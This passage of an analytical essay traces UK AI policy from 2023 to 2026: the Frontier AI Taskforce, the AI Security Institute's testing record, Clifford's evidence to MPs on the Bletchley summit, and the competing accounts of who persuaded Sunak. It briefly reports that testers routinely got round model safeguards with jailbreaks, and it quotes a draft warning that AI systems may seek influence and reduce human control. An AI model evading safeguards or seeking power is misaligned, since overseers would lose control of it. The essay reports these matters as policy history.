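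The government could not enforce the deal either. Clifford told the MPs that the wider testing agreement reached at the summit was not a law, and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The access the companies had earlier promised the Taskforce did not automatically carry over to the new institute, AISI. Ministers wrote in November that they would "seek" the same access for it.

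### AISI's record since the summit

AISI began with the Taskforce's researchers, its advisory board and Hogarth as chair. Mian told MPs that the original £100 million covered that financial year and the next. Ministers promised to keep funding at the second year's level each year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. This made the institute much more secure than a taskforce, though less secure than the word "permanent" suggests.

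The AI Security Institute tested its first model before release within a few months. *Our fourth progress report* (2024) does not name the model. Three people later told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, and two of them said it had found no significant new risk. In April 2024, the institute found in tests of already public models that even basic jailbreaks defeated their safeguards.

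It would not tell the public which models those were, Computer Weekly reported in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The article also cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI and questioned the reliance on voluntary testing.

*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that AISI had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary in November 2024. That figure includes models that were already on sale. TIME counted at least three tests before release: Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. British and American testers, working together, found that they could "routinely" get round the safeguards of one version of Claude.

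Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute could not publish all its results because some were sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a company fixed the problems it found. TIME concluded in January 2025 that the institute had not yet proved that its testing made AI systems safer. The institute had shown that a government could do such testing, which many people had doubted in early 2023. By November 2024, there were ten similar bodies around the world.

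By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. It had grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in about two years, according to *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, a Cooperative AI Foundation notice about a departing employee. Ilott and Leung had expected the government to give the institute a basis in law, which would have made it less dependent on the companies' goodwill. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (October 2026) still described a "delicate path" for the institute as calls for regulation grew louder.

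On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. According to SC Media UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*, the government said the new name would reflect its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. Labour ministers chose the name, but Hogarth had put national security first 17 months earlier.

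It is uncertain whether he is still chair. The last term listed in the government's register of his interests ended on 9 December 2025, but officials last updated the register in February of that year, so it would not show a renewal. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a new deputy to the chair on 23 September 2026.

Oliver Ilott, the first director, moved up to a senior AI post in DSIT, and Adam Beaumont, who had led AI at GCHQ, replaced him temporarily, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former AI adviser, took over in August 2026. By November he shared the leadership with Nate Burnikell, and both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

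### Hogarth's choices and Sunak's

Much of what made the Taskforce succeed was in place before Hogarth arrived or came from people above him. Ministers had committed the £100 million in April. Sunak had secured the promise of access in May and set a deadline by announcing the summit on 7 June. The March Budget funded the computing power. Hogarth reported that the Taskforce had "supported" DSIT and the University of Bristol in setting up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips that was still unbuilt when he wrote. But in April the government had already given the Taskforce a part in deciding how to spend the Budget money.

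Sunak also gave him a director, Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office. Hogarth thanked No 10 for releasing Ilott and admired his "General Groves energy", a reference to the officer who ran the project to build the atomic bomb. Other departments tend to respond to a new unit when its director has just come from the prime minister's office.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had recruited Rajkumar, and Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the country's efforts on frontier AI safety, without specifying which. Rajkumar joined in April, just before the government's message changed, and worked directly for the minister responsible. He is at least as plausible a source of that change inside DSIT as Hogarth, who arrived when it was nearly complete.

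Hogarth's influence is clearest in whom he recruited. He spent the money mainly on researchers from the leading companies and universities, rather than on consultants or outside projects. He put alignment researchers and intelligence officials on one board, and told the Lords that he thought its members had never sat together before. He also chose to do a few things quickly, an approach he said he had learned from building start-ups. His recruitment had effects well beyond the Taskforce. Leung, whom he hired in October 2023, became AISI's chief technology officer and later the prime minister's AI adviser.

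Another chair with the same instructions might have hired some of the same people, because very few people had ever tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities. But another chair could easily have filled the team with civil servants and professors of ethics, or started with the call centres. Lawrence told the Lords that a central group of experts, like Hogarth's, takes in new knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation.

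As chair, Hogarth gave priority to cyber-attacks and biological weapons, the dangers that Clifford talked about. This was somewhat different from what his essay on God-like AI would lead readers to expect. He told the Lords that he was responding to briefings about urgent risks. These priorities also suited the officials he had to work with, since GCHQ knows a great deal about hacking but has no department working on superintelligence.

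Of Sunak's decisions, Hogarth is most likely to have influenced the one to make the Taskforce permanent. He reported to the prime minister and had a working team to show him. On 12 September he told the Lords that the companies were "marking their own homework", and that testing for threats to national security needed experts from inside the state. Sunak made both points six weeks later when he announced AISI. The homework line is a stock phrase, so Sunak's use of both arguments is better evidence of Hogarth's influence than the phrase alone would be.

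Hogarth credited ministers, writing in February 2024 that Sunak and Donelan "took the call to double down on the bet they had made". As their appointee, he would have been unwise to write anything else, and the ministers could have made that decision on his advice.

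## Testimony to Parliament: how Matt Clifford prepared the summit

Unlike Hogarth, who described his work in his own reports, Clifford answered MPs' questions about his. On 8 November 2023, six days after the summit ended, he and the DSIT official Emran Mian gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which asked about a hundred questions. Clifford was two days from the end of the job and had good reason to present it as a success, so his evidence is more reliable on how he prepared the summit than on how much it achieved.

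Clifford claimed no credit for the idea of the summit. He spoke of the time "when the Prime Minister decided to hold the summit", and presented the thinking behind it as Sunak's own. A prime minister's appointee would normally say this to Parliament, so it is weak evidence that the idea was Sunak's. The MPs did not ask whether anyone had suggested it to Sunak, or about Clifford's work that spring on the Taskforce, his only government post on AI when Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. Clifford writes on his website that he led the design work for the Taskforce, a larger role than "adviser", the term the government used in its April announcement.

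Clifford volunteered little. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked why he wasn't going to work for AISI, he said he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders" and would support the institute in whatever way it asked. He did not mention something the MPs might have wanted to know: according to the government's register, he had joined the institute's advisory board five days earlier. His answer wasn't false, since a board seat is not a full-time job.

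### Why hold a summit on safety?

Clifford based his case on what he expected to happen in 2024. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and was rumoured to have spent about $60 million training it. Clifford thought the next models would cost 10 to 100 times as much. He said that more investment makes a model more capable, but that neither governments nor the developers can predict what it will be able to do in a particular field. By default, the companies would then make it available to almost anyone, including people who wished Britain harm.

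Clifford doubted that the companies could deal with this alone, because only governments knew enough to test for threats to national security and the companies were competing with one another. Sunak had given the same two reasons at the Royal Society. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which Clifford considered responsible, but the company had no serious rival at the time. He expected much more commercial pressure to release the next version early.

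This is a good argument for testing models even if there is no risk of extinction, since it requires only that a model might help somebody plan an attack. The forecast is harder to judge, because the companies knew best what they would spend but also gained from talk of how powerful their products would become. In a PoliticsHome article published before the summit, Clifford supported a similar warning by quoting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had told the US Senate that such systems "could be misused on a grand scale".

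Clifford didn't expect human-level AI within two years, but he told the MPs that very intelligent people in the field thought it possible within a decade. He said it would be "a shock to our entire way of thinking about life". This is stronger than anything he said about the long term on TalkTV, though he was talking about human-level AI, not extinction.

There were more practical reasons for choosing safety as the subject. People had often asked Clifford why an investor would stress safety rather than innovation, and he answered that only safe AI would be adopted, much as ministers had argued in March. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7. That would have made sense even if Sunak had thought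 extinction very unlikely, because other governments had already taken up the more ordinary subjects.

### Ten weeks of preparation

Ministers had decided very little about the summit when they announced Clifford and Jonathan Black as its organisers on 10 August. *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, listed the questions still open that day, including the summit's date, guest list and intended results, the place of civil society, and whether China could take part. Clifford could therefore still influence most of what happened at the summit.

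On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit, beginning with a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. It said that Clifford and Black were starting discussions with other countries and AI companies that week, which left them about eight weeks to prepare. Clifford told the MPs that his team was soon talking to the White House and the US Department of Commerce every week, and later every day.

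Clifford did not explain how he and Black had divided the work. Black had negotiated for Britain at the G7 and G20. The UK government described Clifford as "one of the only private sector representatives" to get this kind of diplomatic role. Some of the credit for the diplomacy must therefore go to Black, who did not appear before the committee, and to the civil servants in DSIT, whom Clifford praised warmly.

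Much of the negotiating was over before the delegates arrived, since the government announced the Bletchley declaration as the summit opened. On 19 October, Fortune (2023) had quoted a draft containing a warning that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". By 1 November the negotiators had settled on a milder phrase about alignment with human intent. If the British hosts wrote the draft, as hosts usually do, they were more willing than some of their guests to describe AI as seeking power. It is unclear whether Clifford, Black or an official chose the draft's wording. Ministers returned to similar language in February 2024, in their response to the white paper.

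The organisers invited nine companies to the session on testing. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Clifford's team added Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral, a French company chosen to represent open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Clifford hoped the agreement would eventually cover any company working so close to the frontier that nobody knew a model's abilities when training began. This test is sensible because it is based on danger rather than the size of the firm, but he relied mainly on the White House's selection for the first list.

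Alex Davies-Jones, a shadow technology minister, accused the government of keeping Labour "in the dark" about its plans for the summit, according to PoliticsHome.

### China and the second day

Clifford said his team had decided early on that the first day would be broad and that Sunak would meet only "like-minded" countries on the second. At the same time, Michelle Donelan would chair a separate meeting for ministers from all the countries.

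| Session | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Roundtables, 1 November | Governments, including China's, with companies, academics and civil society | Summaries of eight discussions |
| Donelan's meeting, 2 November | Ministers from all 28 countries, including China | A joint report on the science of AI |
| Sunak's meeting, 2 November | Ten countries, the EU and nine companies, without China | A statement on testing models |

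Aaron Bell, a Conservative member of the committee, asked what disagreement had kept China out of the testing agreement. Clifford said there had been none. He explained that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, and Western ones did not serve customers inside it. He added that testing for national security threats required a level of trust that Britain had with its allies but not with China.

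The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023) supports Clifford on the main point. Published on 16 October, it already had Sunak meeting "a small group" while Donelan met her international counterparts. China accepted its invitation only in the week before the summit, as Chen and Goh reported for Reuters, so the organisers had not improvised the split after an argument with the Chinese delegation. Still, events had looked less orderly at the time than Clifford's explanation suggested. British officials had declined to say why China was missing from the second day's senior meeting, and Chinese officials had to announce that their minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the other one.

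Of the decisions about the summit, the invitation to China is the one Clifford seems most likely to have influenced. He had said on television in June that countries such as China should hear the same message about AI. The government had not yet decided whether to invite China when he was appointed, and in October he argued publicly for a conversation that included countries "with whom we have profound differences". But the Tony Blair Institute also wanted China there, James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had visited Beijing in August, and Sunak took the political risk. According to The Independent, Sunak argued that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Clifford told the committee that he had done "a lot of work with the Chinese Government", but he did not say that he had persuaded anyone to invite it.

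### Was bias a safety issue?

Greg Clark, the committee's chair, began by asking Clifford to define safety. Clifford said it was partly about what powerful AI systems can do, who has access to them and how far to limit that access, and partly about whether the systems' actions match the intentions of the people using them. Clark asked whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, and Clifford said it was. He rejected the distinction between short-term and long-term risks because he thought 12 months was a long time in AI.

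Before the summit, ministers had defined safety just as broadly but had not given every part of it the same attention. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) set misuse and loss of control as the event's focus. It described bias, misinformation and mass automation as "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies. Bias was on the agenda in one of the four sessions on risk, so Clifford was right that the organisers had not excluded it, though the critics were also right that it was not the summit's purpose.

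Clifford conceded some of this himself. Asked where agreement had been hardest to reach, he included the question of whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues at all. (The others were open-source models, and what to do about a market in which a few companies make the AI that everyone else uses.)

The delegates' discussions were less one-sided than the official focus. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) covers all eight discussions. The group on loss of control thought that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out in future. It also raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development, which Sunak had not proposed. The group on society called the known risks of frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

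Kamala Harris, the US vice president, made a similar point in a speech at the American embassy on the first day. She described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Michael Frank, who quoted her in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* for CSIS, a Washington think tank, thought this was the most contentious subject of the summit. Critics feared that a focus on frontier models would draw attention away from existing harms.

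Clark had the same worry about British policy. On the day the summit closed, he called for near-term problems to be treated as urgently as frontier risks (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment*, 2023). At the hearing he pressed Mian on what the government was doing about them. Harris had said that the new American AI safety institute would give regulators technical guidance, including on discrimination by algorithms. Mian could not say whether Britain's AISI would do the same. When he said the government was "moving very quickly" on safety, Clark asked whether a biased algorithm for screening tenants was not a safety issue too.

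Mian replied that safety included existing problems, but a few minutes earlier he had called harms from the use of AI "non-safety issues". He also could not tell Clark whether the Electoral Commission had the powers it needed to deal with deepfakes. The previous day's King's Speech, which set out the government's planned laws, had contained no AI bill.

Clifford supported his colleague, saying that outside the most capable general-purpose models, AI mostly makes familiar problems larger, so regulators may need more staff and skills rather than new powers. This is reasonable, since people can fake photographs without AI, but Clark replied that it was worth checking whether regulators had enough powers before assuming they did. The exchange suggests that the broad definition of safety had little effect on policy. The government had built a new institute for frontier risks, while for bias it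 relied on existing regulators whose powers it had not finished reviewing.

### The complaint from civil society

More than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak two days before the summit, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter. The signatories thought the agenda dwelt on "remote" existential risks while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. They also objected to the guest list, arguing that a few companies were helping to shape the rules for their own products while the workers and communities most affected had little say.

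Butler told the witnesses that some organisations had felt left out. Mian answered that the press had "massively oversold" the division between groups worried about present harms and companies worried about existential ones. He said the government had published a list of the civil society organisations that attended, and that they were not all on one side of that division. He also mentioned earlier meetings with the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK, which represents technology companies.

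Mian's reply answers the complaint about the agenda better than the one about the guests. The signatories had written that the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited", and listing the bodies that were selected does not disprove that. None of the bodies he mentioned is a trade union. Frank reported that most of the civil society groups in London that week met at the British Library because they had no invitation to Bletchley. ITPro Today cited an anonymous source who said that Harris's office had helped to get some civil society leaders invited, so the Americans may have been partly responsible for the balance that Mian defended.

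The organisers gave two explanations for limiting the summit to about 100 people. Clifford blamed the small venue, according to Verdict, while the official introduction said a focused discussion required a small event. Both explanations may be true, although the government had chosen the venue.

Clifford was more persuasive about the charge of "regulatory capture". He told the committee that a company building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny, and that the testing fell on very large corporations, not small firms. Companies that had captured the government would be unlikely to have asked it for an extra burden. But the burden was voluntary. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) that if industry set the tone, the resulting regulation would entrench its interests.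 Clifford's reply does not rule that out, because large companies can afford tests that a new rival might not be able to.

### Four outcomes

Clifford said the summit mattered most because it put AI safety on the international agenda, and that in the summer he and his colleagues would probably have settled for that. He claimed four further results: the Bletchley declaration, the scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, the agreement on testing models before release, and the promise of two more summits. He said these were at "the upper end of what we hoped for in the summer".

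Gill reached nearly the same verdict in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, an assessment for the Institute for Government. He wrote that two weeks earlier the package would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes", and that Sunak had achieved his aims, "albeit narrow ones". His agreement is stronger evidence than Clifford's opinion, because he had not organised the event. He also noticed weaknesses that Clifford did not mention. Important guests had confirmed very late, and other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to lead. Gill thought British influence over AI might already have peaked.

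Some of the other praise came from less independent sources. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* credits the summit with having "moved the world forward on AI safety", but Black was a fellow of the school. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), whose Tino Cuéllar had chaired a roundtable, praised Britain for getting China, India and others to sign the commitment on testing, though they had not signed it.

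Butler asked whether the declaration was binding. Clifford said it was a communiqué, not a treaty, and created no formal obligations. The testing agreement was not binding either, but he described it more generously than any other outcome. He told her that in the second day's statement the companies "agree to provide access" for testing before release. The UK Government text contains no such promise. In it, the companies and governments recognised the importance of working together on tests, and the governments planned to build up their ability to carry them out. The companies may have promised more at the meeting than they were willing to publish.

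Perrigo wondered how the agreement differed from the access that three companies had already promised Britain in June. Judging by Clifford's evidence, the main difference was that the agreement covered nine companies and included several other governments. But the statement gives each government the main role in testing models developed in its own country. Most of the companies were American, so on paper the United States gained more from this than Britain did.

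The scientific report was a more modest promise and easier to keep, because Bengio's panel was to summarise existing research without making recommendations. Bell worried that the report would be out of date before 28 countries could agree on it, and Clifford said this was why his side had pushed for another summit in six months instead of a year.

Clifford valued the future summits because they would keep governments returning to the subject. He said that South Korea and France had accepted the idea of a safety summit, but the hosts would decide what to discuss. France later called its meeting, in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* accuses the summit of "boosterism" and of abandoning the caution of the earlier events. Sixty countries signed a declaration there on "inclusive" AI, according to Chatham House's *Independent Thinking*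 (2025), but Britain, which had started the series, refused to sign.

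## Interviews and reporting: who persuaded Sunak

Clifford told MPs that the summit was Sunak's decision, and they did not ask him who had suggested it. People closer to the decision have since spoken to journalists and podcasters, crediting the heads of the AI companies, the staff of No 10 or Sunak himself. None of them describes Clifford or Hogarth changing Sunak's mind. They also contradict one another, especially about 24 May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to Downing Street.

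### Three versions of one meeting

Sunak gave his version in May 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Microsoft president Brad Smith's podcast, Tools and Weapons. By then Sunak was a paid adviser to Anthropic and also advised Microsoft. He said the three men had told him that the technology was improving so fast that it surprised even them, and that it would bring new risks during his time in office, so he should start thinking about those risks now. Sunak thought about it overnight. The next day he told his team, "We need to do something about this," and said that world leaders needed their own forum on AI, with the companies in the room.

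According to two people with knowledge of the meeting who spoke to TIME, Sunak himself brought up the dangers of AI. The conversation began politely, with what AI could do for the British economy. Sunak then surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning for November.

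Ritchie and colleagues give a third version, in which the company heads discussed existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Their source is a 2024 article by the journalist Vincent Manancourt.

TIME's version has a problem with dates. The declaration is plainly the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety did not publish that until 30 May, six days after the meeting. (The pause letter had been public since March, but it did not compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war.) Sunak might have seen the statement early. The Center published it with signatures, which it must have collected beforehand, so the three men may well have signed by 24 May. Somebody would still have had to tell Sunak about it. That would matter a good deal in judging who influenced him, because the obvious person to tell him would be an adviser who knew the signatories.

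TIME's sources more likely merged two conversations. TIME published their recollections some 20 months after the meeting and did not mention that the statement was still private at the time, a detail a reporter who knew it would be unlikely to leave out. Sunak also had later chances to ask the question. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* covers an event in June, after the statement had come out, where he spoke alongside Hassabis.

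A mistake about the declaration would not discredit the rest of what TIME's sources said. The joint statement that the UK Government issued on the day mentions "existential threats", so the subject did come up. It's harder to tell who raised it. Sunak credits his visitors with the warning, which is some reason to believe him, since politicians don't often understate their own foresight. But one of those visitors runs a company that now pays him, and he was talking to the president of another company that he advises. Both people in that conversation could like a story that makes technology executives look responsible.

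### Whose idea was the summit?

The Daily Mail's *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* (2023) is the nearest thing to a contemporary record of the summit idea. It appeared on 27 May, three days after Sunak met the company heads, and reported that he already considered the March white paper out of date and that his own MPs were pressing him to host an annual international summit on AI. Such pressure rarely builds in three days, so some Conservative MPs had probably been talking about a summit before the meeting. A Lords committee had already proposed a London summit on AI ethics in 2018.

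The accounts can be ranked by how close their sources were to the event, but the closest witness spoke last:

| Account | Closeness | Delay | Who raised the risks | Where the summit came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, on Tools and Weapons | In the room | Three years | The company heads | Sunak, the next day |
| Two sources of TIME | "Knowledge of the meeting" | 20 months | Sunak | An existing plan |
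| Daily Mail | Unnamed sources, perhaps in No 10 or among MPs | Three days | Not reported | Conservative MPs wanted one |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Second-hand | About two years | Not specified | The company heads suggested it |

Sunak's dates are imprecise in places. He told Smith that he asked in "early '23" for a summit within six months. The summit opened at Bletchley a little over five months after 25 May, so "six months" fits a decision in late May much better than "early '23" does. A decision the morning after the meeting would have left 13 days before the government announced the summit on 7 June. That is quick, but the announcement committed the government to very little.

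He also remembered resistance inside the government from officials who worried that they couldn't organise a global summit on a new subject in time. He compared their reaction to *Yes, Prime Minister*, the television comedy in which a civil servant calls a decision "brave" when he means disastrous. If his account is accurate, the push for a summit did not come from the permanent civil service, though it may have come from a political adviser.

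The three versions may differ less than they seem to. Perhaps the company heads remarked that Britain would be a good place for governments to meet, Sunak had already heard something similar from his MPs, and by the next morning he had decided. TIME's sources, looking back from 2025, could easily have misdated the invitation by a few days. This is a guess, but it requires only that each witness got the order of events slightly wrong.

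### Henry de Zoete and the earlier warnings

Sunak told Smith about one decisive conversation, but warnings had been reaching his government for months. Will Dunn collected several of them for the New Statesman in *The silent coup* (2026). He interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of whom asked him not to name them.

Henry de Zoete is at the centre of the most important story. On arriving in No 10, he went to Simon Case, the cabinet secretary, who was then Britain's most senior civil servant. He told Case that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently been to the White House with a warning that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risks they might pose. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman sat down with Sunak and played him a convincing deepfake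 of "his own voice". (It isn't clear from Dunn's sentence whose voice it was. Hearing himself would presumably have made more of an impression on Sunak.)

De Zoete had useful connections in both Silicon Valley and British politics. According to Dunn, he had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, probably through Y Combinator, which Altman used to run and which invested in de Zoete's energy-switching company. He had also worked with Dominic Cummings at the Department for Education and on the campaign to leave the European Union. Dunn says he arrived in Downing Street in 2022, but his official government biography dates his job as the prime minister's AI adviser from 2023. The difference may not matter much, because de Zoete had been on the Cabinet Office's board since 2020 and could have talked to Case before becoming the AI adviser.

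Dunn does not say who told him about this conversation. Case spoke to Dunn on the record about a later cabinet meeting, so he may have been the source here too. If so, the story deserves some weight, since Case had no obvious reason to exaggerate what de Zoete did.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic gave that briefing to Sunak himself. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted the jobs that former ministers took, recorded that, apart from large events, Sunak had met the company only once while in office, at the roundtable on 24 May. So either Anthropic's executives briefed other people in government, or the briefing that de Zoete arranged was the 24 May meeting. If it was that meeting, an adviser in No 10 set up the conversation that Sunak remembers as the turning point.

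Hassabis may also have brought the concern to Sunak. Dunn writes that he briefed Sunak in 2023 about whether AI posed an existential threat, but gives no month, so this may have been the May meeting. Hassabis had other opportunities to speak to the government. The Independent called him "a government adviser on AI" in June, and his company was based in London. In November 2024 he addressed Keir Starmer's cabinet and, according to Dunn, presented AI as a solution to the government's problems rather than a problem for it. The change may partly reflect what each government wanted to know. Sunak's government had asked him about danger, while Starmer's ministers badly needed growth and cheaper public services.

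Soon after ChatGPT came out, Geoffrey Hinton also warned a minister in person, telling Alex Burghart of the Cabinet Office that superintelligence carried huge risks. One former official told Dunn that the government had at first worried about a "Terminator 2 scenario" in which chatbots launched nuclear weapons. Hinton took that seriously too, but was more immediately concerned about persuasion. Someone at the meeting recalled him saying that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asking what a superintelligence might get people to do.

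These earlier contacts make the meeting of 24 May seem less of a revelation. Sunak had already heard a deepfake from Altman, and his own adviser had been passing on the companies' warnings, so he could well have arrived with questions about risk, as TIME's sources said he did. His account of a single decisive moment is probably too simple, since people often forget the earlier conversations that prepared them to act.

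Dunn's sources had their own reasons to shape the story. One person who was in No 10 described a "tense" competition for money, staff and power over AI after ChatGPT's launch, with a new department, a new minister and several digital units all trying to take charge. That contest may have affected what people remember, leading those who lost to recall their rivals as slow and those who won to recall seeing the danger first.

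### What Clifford and Hogarth have said

In a March 2024 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Clifford credited much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's belief that there was "a limited window of time to act". He said Sunak also believed that Britain was small and nimble enough to do things that other AI powers could not. Clifford did not describe persuading Sunak of anything, but he said that having DeepMind in the country had given politicians access to people like Hassabis, which "makes a big difference".

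Clifford's own brief in the spring seems to have been about the economy rather than extinction risk. The start-up news site Sifted interviewed him soon after his appointment and described the Taskforce as a way to use foundation models to support the economy. When asked about sovereign AI capabilities, he turned to "the specific question" the government had asked him to look at. This fits the April announcement of the Taskforce, which was mostly about productivity and public services.

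Clifford may still have helped AI companies gain access to the government. A 2024 TIME profile described him as on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI firms and said he believed he could bridge the gap between government and industry. He told the magazine that governments had protocols for talking to one another, but until 2023 had none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. Given that view, and his appointment a month before the heads of the two companies came to Downing Street, he could plausibly have been a go-between. But TIME credits him with helping to design the Taskforce and leading the summit negotiations, and does not connect him with the meeting.

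Hogarth has said even less about Sunak. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (September 2023), he recalled that AI company founders had told him things about the future "that just weren't really visible in any public setting", which had made him uncomfortable. Sunak might have wanted to know these things in April or May, but Hogarth did not mention telling him before becoming chair. The UK government announced Hogarth's appointment 11 days after it announced the summit.

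Silence from advisers is usually weak evidence, because discretion is part of the job. Clifford's silence counts for a bit more because he is open about his part in 2023. On his website, he claims to have led the Taskforce's design and the summit's preparations. If he had also suggested the summit, or convinced Sunak that AI might be catastrophic, one might expect him to have hinted at it by now.

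Sunak's recollections also weaken the case for Clifford's influence over the decision to invite China. Sunak told Smith that he had "wrestled" with it, since leaving China out would have been the easy course, and had talked it through with Joe Biden, the secretary of state Antony Blinken and the national security adviser Jake Sullivan. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the government had settled the question early, because a conversation about governing AI would not be credible without China. Ritchie and colleagues attribute much the same view to Sunak's team as a whole. Clifford may have argued for the invitation, but he was one voice among several.

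Sunak warmly praised his summit team, saying that a prime minister can announce things and make a few important phone calls, but somebody has to visit the capitals and the companies. He named nobody, but his description fits Clifford and Jonathan Black. He was crediting the team with carrying out the idea, not with having it.

### Sunak's views and his employers

It isn't obvious that anyone persuaded Sunak that AI might cause human extinction. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reported that the statement of 24 May was the first time he had publicly acknowledged such a threat. But when asked in June whether he believed in an existential risk, he talked about jobs and about "bad actors" misusing the technology, according to The Independent. In October he read the extinction statement aloud and then told people not to lose sleep over it. Recalling the May meeting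 three years later, he said the company heads had warned him of "new risks", but he did not mention extinction. They may have persuaded him only that governments had to prepare for serious dangers, which would have been enough to justify a summit and a testing institute.

They also did not persuade Sunak that AI needed new laws. In November 2025 he told the columnist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" and that companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the researchers in London who tested their models (Olson 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). Olson thought his view had softened considerably since 2023. His position on legislation had changed less than that suggests, because he had also opposed a rush to regulate in 2023, though he then expected binding rules to become necessary at some point.

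By May 2026 Sunak wanted firmer oversight of AI. Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that the company had limited its release to give defenders time to prepare. Sunak told Smith that governments probably could not go on with "an ad hoc approach". At a minimum, he said, they should set a threshold for the most capable models and have developers submit those models to an independent expert body with links to the state. He spoke of guidelines and guardrails but did not say whether they should be legally binding.

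Sunak's employers have a large stake in these questions. *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he advises Goldman Sachs, Microsoft and Anthropic. It quotes him telling small-business owners that working with Microsoft and Anthropic had left him "even more convinced" of how much AI would change and how quickly. By his own account, then, the work has strengthened a view he already held. He added "I would say this, wouldn't I?" when he defended Anthropic's handling of Mythos and reminded listeners that he was an adviser there.

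The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments allowed the Anthropic job on conditions. For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby the British government or initiate contact with it on the company's behalf, and he had to avoid advising on anything that conflicted with his time as prime minister. He told the committee that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. The committee found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job, and noted that Anthropic had approached him after he stopped leading the Conservative Party. Elliott (2026) was harsher in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, an interview for The House magazine, calling him a man "paid to keep the regulators at bay". That description goes beyond what the committee's letter supports, since he had agreed not to lobby in Britain, but a company can benefit from a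 former prime minister's standing without asking him to lobby.

Sunak's later jobs are a reason to doubt the parts of his story that rest mainly on his word, such as the order in which people spoke on 24 May and the overnight decision to hold a summit. There is less reason to doubt the companies' warning and their promise of access to models, because his government published both in 2023, two years before Anthropic hired him.

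### The rival explanations

The table applies the four tests of influence to the decision to hold a summit on AI safety, which Sunak announced on 7 June 2023.

| Explanation | Access to Sunak before the decision | Idea came before the policy | Distinctive shared detail | Confirmed by people present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads | Yes | Yes for the warning, disputed for the summit | "Existential threats" in the joint statement | Yes, by Sunak |
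| Scientists' public warnings | Mostly through the news | Yes | Yes, ministers cited the extinction statement | No |
| Sunak's interest in technology | Not applicable | Yes | None | Yes, by Clifford and Sunak |
| A British role after Brexit | Not applicable | Yes, since 2018 at the latest | Britain as host | In part, by the Daily Mail's report on MPs |
| De Zoete | Yes, probably by early 2023 | Yes for the warning | None | Yes, by an unnamed source |
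| Clifford | Yes, from 24 April | Nothing on record | None | No |
| Hogarth | Nothing on record | His essay in April, which did not propose this summit | None | No |
| Tony Blair Institute authors | Nothing on record | No, they published on 13 June | None | No |

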